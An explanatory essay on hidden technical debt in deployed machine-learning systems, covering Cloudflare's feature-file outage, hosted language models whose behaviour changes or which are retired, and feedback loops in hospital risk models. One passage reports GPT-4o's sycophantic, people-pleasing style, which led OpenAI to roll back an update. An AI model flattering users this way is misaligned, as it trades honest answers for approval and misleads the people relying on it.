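The program that builds the feature file gets its list of features from ClickHouse, a database that spreads each table over many machines. Users query a table in a database named "default", and ClickHouse fetches the rows from underlying tables in another database, "r0". Users already had access to r0, but the lists of tables and columns that ClickHouse showed them left it out. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making that access explicit so that ClickHouse could apply limits and permissions to each user separately. The change was sensible and made the lists more accurate.

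The file-building program queried the name and type of every column in one table and turned each column into a feature. The query did not specify a database, because it had only ever returned columns from the default database. Once the r0 database became visible, the query returned the same columns from there too. A table with columns A, B and C would now produce the list A, A, B, B, C, C.

All customer traffic passes through a program called the proxy, which reserves memory for the features in advance to save time. It had room for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that Cloudflare used. Prince writes that the faulty file had doubled in size and contained more than 200 features. He does not explain how doubling a list of about 60 features would take it past 200.

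| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services to an older proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new feature files |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
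| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Diagnosis took more than two hours, partly because the fault came and went. The permission change was reaching the database machines gradually. Every five minutes the query ran on one part of the cluster, and it produced a faulty file only if that part already had the change. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again, until every database machine had the new permissions and every file was bad. Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time, although it ran on other companies' machines, and this made an attack seem more likely.

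### One proxy crashed and the other gave everyone a zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the fault affected the two groups differently. In the new proxy, the code that read the file returned an error when it found too many features. The next instruction, "unwrap", takes the result of an operation and stops the program if there is none, so the proxy stopped and visitors saw an error page. Other Cloudflare products that relied on the proxy also failed. One was Turnstile, which checks that whoever is logging in is a person, and without it most customers could not reach the dashboard where they control their settings.

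The old proxy kept running but miscalculated the scores, giving every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked likely bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. Customers who did not use the score noticed nothing. Prince does not estimate how many visitors these rules blocked.

The lecture notes *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), written for a Stanford course, distinguish between two things engineers expect of a system, that it responds on time and that its predictions are good. A crash or a timeout usually leaves an error message, but bad predictions may leave no trace, since a program can pass on a wrong number as easily as a right one. This is why Cloudflare's wrong bot scores were harder to notice than the crash. During the incident, its engineers moved two services to the older proxy because the damage there was smaller, which was reasonable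 for services that had little use for a bot score. But for a shop that blocked suspected bots, a score of zero for every visitor could be as bad as an error page.

Sculley and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring that would have helped here. One compares the distribution of predictions with the distribution of real outcomes, and a sudden run of zeros would stand out. The other alerts a person when a system takes an action more often than a set limit. If a customer's rule normally blocks a tenth of visitors and starts blocking nearly all of them, the rule or the score is probably wrong. Unlike undeclared consumers, who use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, these customers had entered their rules in Cloudflare's own system, so Cloudflare could in principle have warned them.

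### Why no compiler noticed

A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, can catch broken dependencies between pieces of code. If a programmer deletes a function that another part calls, the compiler reports the missing function before anyone runs the program. Cloudflare's permission change triggered no such report because the query was still valid and still returned names and types. The file builder depended on the results covering only one database, and nobody had written that assumption down where a tool could check it. This is a data dependency, and Sculley and colleagues argue that such dependencies cause more trouble than dependencies between pieces of code because they are harder to detect.

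"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" distinguishes unstable data dependencies from underutilized ones. An unstable dependency is an input whose behaviour changes over time, for instance because another model produces it or another team owns it. Even improving such an input can do unpredictable harm, as the restaurant's corrected map did to the delivery model and Cloudflare's more accurate column list did to the file builder.

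The usual remedy is a versioned copy, a frozen version of the input that stays in use until someone has tested the new one. However, the copy goes out of date, and the team has to maintain several versions. Staleness matters for a bot detector that Cloudflare refreshes every five minutes. Yet Cloudflare ended the outage by sending out an older file by hand. If each proxy had automatically kept its last working file, the features would have been about three hours old by the time engineers fixed the query. The detector would have been somewhat less accurate against new bots, which is much less serious than an outage.

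An underutilized dependency is an input that a model hardly needs but that can still break it. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers as features in its model. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model, which still relied on them for some products, starts making mistakes. Teams also accumulate such features when they add a group of them without testing each one, or accept a complicated feature for a tiny gain in accuracy.

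To find them, a team can retrain the model without each feature in turn and see whether its predictions get worse. This leave-one-feature-out test takes 60 training runs for 60 features, and the team has to repeat it as the data change. The test can also make useful features look worthless. In the earlier example of a model that estimates a quantity s with variance 1, suppose the model receives two identical copies of a feature whose noise variance is 0.25. The error stays at 0.20 if the team removes either copy, but rises to 1 if it removes both. The team should therefore remove one feature at a time and repeat the test after each removal, or test pairs as well, which takes another 1,770 runs for 60 features.

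Sculley and colleagues also recommend annotating data sources and features, as Google's ad team did. Automated checks can then confirm that every source is annotated and trace a model's full chain of dependencies, which makes it safer to change or delete a source. Someone has to write the annotations and keep them current. This probably would not have prevented Cloudflare's outage, because someone would first have had to think of a list of column names as a data source.

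ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes a further safeguard that Google built later. The software that serves predictions records samples of live models' inputs, and a data validator compares them with the training data. This is a good way to catch an input that has drifted without causing an error. But Cloudflare's new proxy crashed as soon as it read the file, so a comparison that relied on samples from the live system would have come too late.

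### The code and settings around the model

Cloudflare's query, the program that built the file and the software that loaded it were all glue code, which moves data into and out of a model. Sculley and colleagues worry mainly that glue code ties a system to the peculiarities of one software package and makes alternatives hard to test. Cloudflare's glue code relied on a peculiarity in how one database listed its columns, and a change to the database removed it.

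Glue code for data preparation can become a pipeline jungle when engineers add one source at a time. The restaurant's rain feature might come from a script that copies a weather website, another that matches the weather to postcodes, and a third that fills any gaps with the previous day's value. If a change to the website's layout breaks the first script, the third will repeat the same weather indefinitely, and the model will receive numbers that look normal. Finding such a fault usually means running the whole chain from end to end. Sculley and colleagues advise designing data collection as a whole and scrapping a jungle if necessary, which they admit is a major investment.

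Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described a related problem, undocumented "tribal knowledge" about pipelines. Teams want to change a pipeline quickly when something breaks, which conflicts with recording every change. Prince's account doesn't suggest that Cloudflare had a pipeline jungle, since the faulty part consisted of one query and one file, but even a short pipeline can evidently contain an undocumented assumption.

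Configuration debt builds up in the settings that control a system, such as which features a model uses and how it selects data. Sculley and colleagues write that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of code, and that engineers often treat these lines as an afterthought. The settings are hard to get right because, in their examples, logs may have recorded one feature wrongly for three days, another may be unavailable to the live system and need a substitute, and a third may require extra memory during training. They recommend making it easy to check basic facts about a configuration automatically, and the first fact they list is the number of features used.

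Cloudflare's proxy checked the number of features, but only after the file had reached the network. A program that counted the features and looked for repeated names before sending the file out would have found the fault while the previous file was still in use.

### How much of this was about machine learning

The model's learned behavior played very little part in the outage. The new proxy crashed before the model could use the faulty file, and any oversized configuration file could have caused the same crash. Cloudflare later described the trigger as a failed rollout of its machine-learning classifier, which gives the model a larger role than Prince's account does. The model mattered mainly because it needed fresh inputs, which gave Cloudflare a reason to send an untested file around the world every few minutes.

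The fault might have looked more like a machine-learning problem if the limit had been higher. Prince does not explain how the model reads its features, and a well-written program might have ignored the duplicates. But suppose the model had been a weighted sum like Google's ad model, without a constant term, and had counted every feature twice. A request whose contributions add up to 2 has a probability of 0.88, and doubling the sum to 4 would raise it to 0.98. A request with a sum of −2 would fall from 0.12 to 0.02. The order of the requests would stay the same, but the model would become overconfident. No error message would appear, so the fault would be harder to diagnose than the crash was.

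The system was not separable, because a correct change to database permissions stopped a bot detector and then the proxy around it. Engineers could analyze the failure, but only after more than two hours of misleading symptoms. The repair was local. Cloudflare replaced one file and restarted the proxy without retraining the model or editing anything else, and most services recovered within minutes.

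### Google's count of outages

Cloudflare's outage is a single case, but a company that has run a model for years can count how often the model itself causes an outage. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of the largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines at Google, where both worked as engineers. Their title mentions a decade and their abstract almost 15 years of experience. They classified the outages by whether the cause was related to machine learning and whether it was related to distributed computing, meaning work spread over many machines. They concluded that most outages were not centred on machine learning and were more closely related to the pipeline being distributed.

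According to the lecture notes from Stanford, 60 of the 96 outages (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning, and the other 36 (37.5%) had causes that were. Most of the 60 came from distributed systems, such as a scheduler error, or from the data pipeline, such as a program that joined records from several sources incorrectly. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer, McGlohon (2021) reports different shares from the same study, with 30% of the causes inherent to machine learning and 40% inherent to distributed systems. "Inherent" may be a stricter test than "directly related", though neither source defines its term.

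The boundary between the categories is also uncertain. The lecture notes count incorrectly joined data as an ordinary software failure but list problems with collecting and processing data as specific to machine learning, so Cloudflare's duplicate rows could belong to either group. According to McGlohon, the study drew on post-mortems, which people write when they have noticed that something broke, so a model that quietly gets worse is less likely to be included. The lecture notes argue that failures specific to machine learning can be more dangerous because they are hard to detect and fix, and predict that their share will grow as the surrounding tools improve.

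Underwood tends to play down the difference. In *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021), a talk on keeping such systems reliable, he calls a machine-learning platform almost "just another distributed system". He says that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from a shortage of computing resources, a stalled pipeline or wrong settings. The events he wants engineers to watch for include data that are too big and a model that will not load, which is close to what went wrong at Cloudflare.

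The study gives some support to Drexler's expectation that engineers can manage AI systems with methods from ordinary software, at least for most outages in this pipeline. It is less reassuring about systems with many parts. McGlohon's list of the usual causes includes badly tested releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems, and a system with more parts has more interactions that can go wrong.

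### What Cloudflare changed

In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan from 19 December, Cloudflare reported that it had released configuration changes with fewer safeguards than new software. New software versions went first to employees, then to some free customers and gradually to everyone else, and a monitoring system could withdraw a bad version automatically. Configuration changes skipped all of these stages and reached 90% of the servers within seconds. Cloudflare also concluded that the code that read the feature file should have fallen back on tested default values, and that the proxy should have let traffic through when the bot module failed.

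Before this work was ready, Cloudflare had a second outage. On 5 December, a configuration change to a security tool stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* commented that customers would probably find a second outage with similar causes unacceptable so soon after the first. Cloudflare did not mention a learned component in its explanation. Some code tried to use an object that did not exist, and nothing handled the error. This is probably the best evidence that the November fault was an ordinary software fault.

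In spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them if the network's health declines. If a proxy cannot read a new feature file, it keeps the old one or, if there is none, lets traffic through. Programmers may no longer use "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts, and every service must check that its inputs are in the expected state. AI programs review all code changes against these rules. Cloudflare claims reviewers would have rejected the faulty code before either outage if the rules had been in force earlier.

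That is plausible for the crash, but banning "unwrap" would not have helped customers on the old proxy, which never crashed. The rule about checking inputs would have helped them only if someone had thought to check a file that Cloudflare's own program had produced. Keeping the last working file and releasing changes in stages protect better, because they work even when nobody has foreseen the mistake. Both are ordinary software practice, and Cloudflare already released its software in stages.

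These protections have drawbacks. Letting traffic through when the bot detector fails also lets bots through, and a gradual release delays the response to a new attack. The protections also depend on what the monitoring system measures. Error pages show up in a network's health metrics within minutes, but wrong bot scores may not, so a team that releases a worse model in stages will catch it only if it also measures the quality of the scores.

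## Hosted language models: updates that break software and habits the provider cannot see

Cloudflare could look up which customers relied on its bot score, but model owners often have no such record. According to Sculley and colleagues, a model's predictions are easy to reach, either directly or in stored files and logs. An engineer on another team, usually with a deadline, builds on them because they are convenient and doesn't tell the owner. The engineer's system is then an undeclared consumer. Any change to the model, even an improvement, becomes riskier because it can damage a system the owner doesn't know exists.

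Suppose the restaurant saves its delivery estimates in a shared file, and the shift planner adds them up to decide how many couriers to schedule. On a day with 48 deliveries at 30 minutes each, the total is 24 hours, or three eight-hour shifts. Then the model's owner decides to quote customers a time that couriers will nearly always beat, and the typical estimate rises to 40 minutes. Customers complain less and no program reports an error, but the planner's total is now 32 hours, so the restaurant pays for a fourth courier it doesn't need.

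OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers run language models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive an answer. Each request carries a key tied to a customer's account, so these customers are not undeclared consumers in the usual sense. But the provider doesn't know which of the model's behaviours each customer relies on.

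### Hyrum's law

Programmers know a general form of this problem as Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* explains that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises. An ordinary interface has a modest number of accidental behaviours, such as the order of its results or the wording of an error message. A language model has more than any provider could list, including the length of its answers, its tone, how readily it refuses and whether it puts a heading above a list.

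Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users complain quickly when something they rely on changes, and that their complaints can force an owner to keep behaviour it would rather drop.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of how hosted models' behaviour changes is Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, and the researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompts on eight tasks. One task was to say whether a number is prime, and another was to count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1 (13 gives 10, which gives 1). The table shows results from the revised paper.

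| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not: correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers: correct counts | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Code that worked as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that worked once other text was removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

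For the coding task, the researchers took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, asked for code only, and sent each answer straight to the site's automatic judge. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks before and after its code. A chat window uses these marks to display code, but a Python program that contains them will not run. The number of accepted answers fell from 26 to 5. When the researchers removed the marks and other extra text, 35 answers were accepted.

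GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but any customer's program that ran its answers directly would have performed worse. In the test for independent correction, Q(F′, G) was lower than Q(F, G), although a small edit to G would have turned the loss into a gain. To make that edit, the customer would first have had to find the cause, which Chen and colleagues consider particularly hard when the model is one step in a larger pipeline.

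The same update helped a different program. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering pipeline from LangChain, a popular framework for building on language models. The pipeline accepts answers only in a fixed format. With the March version of GPT-4, it gave the exact answer only 1.2% of the time, partly because the model did not follow the format. With the June version, it did so 37.8% of the time. With GPT-3.5, its score fell by almost nine percentage points between versions.

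Random variation explains little of this. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%.

### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had declined. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mostly from long and expensive pretraining, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper fine-tuning. A model may have a capability but not show it in response to a particular prompt.

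Narayanan and Kapoor had two main objections to the paper's first version. It counted code as a failure if the code came with extra text, without checking whether the code was correct, and all 500 numbers in its prime test were prime. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task and that only the usual answer had changed.

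Chen and colleagues' revised test, reported in the table, addressed both objections. The result for code supports the critics. The result for primes is less clear, because the March GPT-4 scored 84% on the new mixture of numbers, where always guessing "prime" would have scored 50%. The two teams' results probably differ because of how they chose their non-primes. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. About 95% of the non-primes in the range have a factor below 30, and many are even, so the random sample was much easier.

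Even so, the evidence supports the critics' distinction well. The prompt told the models to reason step by step, but in June GPT-4 stopped doing so and answered only yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from the model no longer following the instruction, which is a matter of behaviour. James Zou, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* in "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time" that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining.

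The practical problem remains despite this criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost capability, but said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. That is little help to a developer whose product has stopped working. Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but wrote that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

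### How often a replacement makes things worse

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied the problem from the customer's side. They asked five GPT-3.5 models, released over 18 months, to label online comments as toxic or not, using four prompts and two data sets. They treated each pair of models as a possible update, which gave 80 combinations of update, prompt and data set. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than 5% in 33 of those.

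One of these updates took effect without customers changing anything, because OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo". On one set of comments, this lowered the accuracy of the simplest prompt by 9.6 points and raised that of a prompt with two worked examples by about 4. A developer who had chosen the best prompt before the update might therefore find that another now worked better. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, and even when total accuracy improved, at least one prediction nearly always became wrong.

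Accuracy is a weak measure on the larger set because 959 of its 1,000 comments were not toxic. A program that labeled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, better than any model and prompt in the study. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, a score that depends on finding the toxic comments, so the instability is probably real. But some of the version pairs they compare skip several versions, and few customers would have switched directly between those two.

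Recent models show the same pattern under a stricter test. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times, changing only the model's name in the request. They called a question reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
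|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

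The first upgrade raised all three averages, but a customer whose work resembled the 5% to 8% of questions on which the model got worse would have lost out. The last row shows the same problem as in 2023. The loss of 3.9 points shrank to 0.04 when Xu and Wu used a looser scoring rule that allows small differences in format.

These shares are probably higher than most customers would see, since Xu and Wu deliberately picked tests on which the models were inconsistent. Even on those tests, more than half of the questions in every comparison had practically the same success rate before and after the update.

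### One company's prompts

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how replacing a language model affected their employer, Tursio, which sells a program that turns questions in plain English into database searches. Tursio built the program on a version of GPT-4 in 2023, and each search makes about 33 calls to language models. After OpenAI announced it would retire that version, the old prompts passed 98% of Tursio's tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. In some of the failures, Tursio's code could not read the output, or the new models treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a time.

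GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely than GPT-4 and fills in less of what the user left out. Tursio's short prompts had relied on GPT-4 to fill those gaps. Tursio's engineers rewrote the prompts, sometimes expanding a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. This first migration took a couple of months. Later ones should take a couple of weeks, because the company now has a set of 110 questions for testing them.

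The drop from 100% to 98% is fair evidence that most of the program still worked after the change. The 100% makes the old model look better than it was, because Tursio had adjusted its prompts until every test passed with GPT-4. As with the restaurant's corrected map, the better component gave worse results until someone adjusted the rest of the system.

### When the old model disappears

Customers can often avoid silent updates by requesting a dated version of a model, but only until the provider retires it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim estimates that 82% of these changes came after the model had shut down. The median change came 39 days after the shutdown.

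That 82% may include programs that never broke. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. The search also misses projects that never mentioned the retired model by name. In 14 of 180 genuine cases, the program hid the failure by catching the error and carrying on with a substitute answer. For example, one dog-recognition program told every user that their dog was a golden retriever.

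Longer notice seems to help programmers move on time. About 13% moved late when OpenAI gave a year's notice to leave its Assistants API, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. But 97% were late for one OpenAI model with six months' notice, and leaving the Assistants API requires rewriting code, which may encourage programmers to plan ahead.

Switching models usually took little work. In programs that only send prompts, the typical change touched two files and added six lines, and about 93% of all the changes simply replaced the old model's name. This supports the idea that one model can stand in for another, or at least that programmers assume it can. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned any systematic testing, so many of the programmers could not have known whether the answers had got worse.

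### Names that stay the same

Customers who don't ask for a dated version depend on the provider to say when a model changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine providers. All nine offered some form of versioned name, but only two published a list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider check that the model answering requests is the one described in its safety documents.

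Outsiders can detect some changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that requests a single token from a model every hour and records the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In more than four months of tracking 189 services, it flagged 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay fixed. The method shows that something changed, but customers still have to work out whether it matters.

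### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users' dependence on a model's style became public in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, and it restored the model for paying subscribers.

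In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 13% described practical dependence, such as prompts and routines built around GPT-4o, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One person who used it for creative work wrote that "being unable to use 4o without prior notice is a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what kinds of dependence existed but not how common each was among ChatGPT's users.

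On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The withdrawal took effect on 13 February, although GPT-4o stayed available through the API.

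The 0.1% figure is a good reason to retire a model, but it probably understates how much users depended on GPT-4o. If only paying subscribers could choose the model, its share among them was higher. Of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million.

GPT-4o's sycophancy had also forced OpenAI to roll back an update that April. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing and notes that some users had grown attached to it. They may have valued it partly for the trait that OpenAI regarded as a fault. The restoration fits Feathers's warning, since users made OpenAI keep a behaviour that it had reasons to drop.

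### What a list of customers can tell the provider

Sculley and colleagues suggest preventing undeclared consumers with access restrictions and strict service-level agreements, contracts that state what a service promises. If the restaurant's file of estimates had a password, the shift planner would have to ask for access, and the owner would know to warn the planner before changing the model.

Hosted providers already have accounts, keys and contracts, so they can see who still uses a model and write to them before shutting it down. But the message may not reach anyone who can act on it. Kim found that some developers learned of a retirement only when requests failed, and notes that the e-mail goes to whoever created the key, who may be a contractor. Kim recommends putting the warning in the model's responses, where it would reach the running program.

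Customers could also tell the provider how they use a model. This works best for requirements that a program can check, such as a strict output format, which frozen versions and compatibility tests also protect well. It works less well when customers don't know what they depend on. Tursio could not have told OpenAI that its prompts relied on GPT-4's guesses, because its engineers learned this only when GPT-4.1 stopped guessing.

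Style is harder still, because there is no agreed test for a quality such as warmth, and two users who call GPT-4o warm may mean different things. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) proposes that providers estimate attachment without reading conversations, using signals such as sustained daily use, repeated returns after a retirement notice and voluntary surveys. A provider could use these signals to judge whom a withdrawal will upset and how gradual to make it, but not which features of the model to preserve.

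OpenAI's settings for warmth and enthusiasm let users partly declare what they want the company to keep, for example by choosing the "Friendly" style. But these settings do not bind OpenAI to any particular behaviour, and the models behind them change quickly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had improved in response to GPT-4o's users, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

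## Hospital risk models: predictions that alter the records used for retraining

When people act on a model's predictions, their actions can change the data the model later learns from. Sculley and colleagues call this a feedback loop and note that undeclared consumers can create one without the owner knowing. Feedback loops make it hard for engineers to predict how a model will behave before they release it, a problem the paper calls analysis debt. Loops are harder to notice when they develop slowly, as when a team rarely updates its model.

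In a direct loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on, as Google's ad model did through the auction. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page where one system picks the products and another picks the related reviews. If the first system improves, visitors may click differently on the reviews, which changes the second system's behaviour. The two systems may belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's model could change what another firm's model buys.

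Cloudflare's bot detector failed because engineers elsewhere had changed its inputs. A hospital's risk model can spoil the records used to retrain it even when it works as intended.

### How a successful model spoils its records

Suppose a hospital's model uses warning signs, such as abnormal blood tests, to estimate each patient's risk of an illness. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would fall ill without extra treatment. The model flags the 280 who have the warning signs, including 80 of those 100, and doctors treat everyone it flags. The treatment prevents 60 of the 80 cases.

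| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Illness among the 280 flagged patients | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Illness among the 720 others | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients the model had flagged) | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity (share of well patients it had not flagged) | 77.8% | 72.9% |

The model's alerts prevented 60 people from becoming ill, but its scores have fallen. A model retrained on these records will greatly underestimate how much the warning signs matter. If it is a weighted sum, like Google's ad model, and the warning signs are its only feature, their weight falls from 2.64 to 0.99.

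Suppose the hospital flags anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. The retrained model estimates a 7.1% risk for patients with warning signs, so it flags nobody and all 100 patients fall ill. If the hospital then retrains the model on that year's records alone, the warning signs regain their old weight and the cycle starts again. The illness stays the same throughout. Retraining repaired the delivery model in the restaurant example after someone corrected the map, but here it does the damage because the records combine the course of the illness with the hospital's response to it.

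### Predictions that doctors make come true

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success. It also describes the opposite case, a self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and risky, so the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. Hospitals treat similar patients the same way, so the retrained model gives them a 0% chance. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the records will not show it.

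The usual check on a released model, comparing its predictions with what happened, can mislead in both cases. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that harm patients but remain good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after release. It also finds that when a model gets worse at this, the decline may be a sign that the model is helping. An engineer who looks only at accuracy could therefore keep the ECMO model and withdraw the one that prevented 60 illnesses.

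### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the use of risk models to find out how much damage such loops might do. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023. The simulation used the records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The main models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within five days of admission.

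The simulation took some of the cases in which a model had correctly predicted a bad outcome and changed the record to a good one, as if doctors had acted on the alert and succeeded. Vaid and colleagues call this a label inversion. They varied the share of correct alarms that doctors acted on successfully from 5% to 75%. After each round of training they set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 90% of cases, which means that any loss of quality appears mainly as lower specificity, or more false alarms. They tested three ways of using the models:

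- **Retraining after use.** They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a mortality model on one, used it in the next, and retrained it on the altered records. With only 5% of correct alarms averting a death, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. Out of every 1,000 patients who would survive, the model now raised 730 false alarms instead of 560.
- **Adding a second model.** They used a kidney model first and then trained a mortality model on the records that followed. Of 1,074 deaths in those records, 404 had come within 72 hours of a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. When half of the kidney model's correct alarms succeeded, 185 deaths turned into survivals, and the mortality model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.
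- **Running both models at once.** Doctors received predictions from both models and acted on some of them in random order. Each action changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's earlier prediction invalid. When doctors acted on 10% of correct alarms, 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions became invalid. At 75% the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962.

Neither model was retrained when the two ran together, so for that case Vaid and colleagues measured effective accuracy, meaning the share of all predictions that were both still valid and correct. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the ranges from the published study. These ranges are relative losses, so a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%.

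| Use of the models | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | Specificity | 9% to 39% |
| Training a mortality model after a kidney model had been in use | Specificity | 8% to 15% |
| Running both models at once | Effective accuracy | 1% to 28% |

Running the two models together creates a hidden loop, even though neither receives the other's output and different companies may have built them. If the kidney model raises an alarm, a doctor may give fluids or stop a drug. This changes the patient's blood test results, so the mortality model's estimate from an hour earlier is out of date. The same happens to the kidney estimate when a doctor acts on the mortality alarm first. An engineer could read all the code for both models without finding this connection, because it occurs through the patient's treatment. Each model can therefore pass its own tests even though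 the two affect each other in use.

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals rerun every relevant model after each change in a patient's treatment. This would keep the predictions valid, but it requires continuously collecting fresh data, which is expensive. They think issuing all predictions in one batch every few hours could be harmful, because doctors would be more likely to use outdated predictions.

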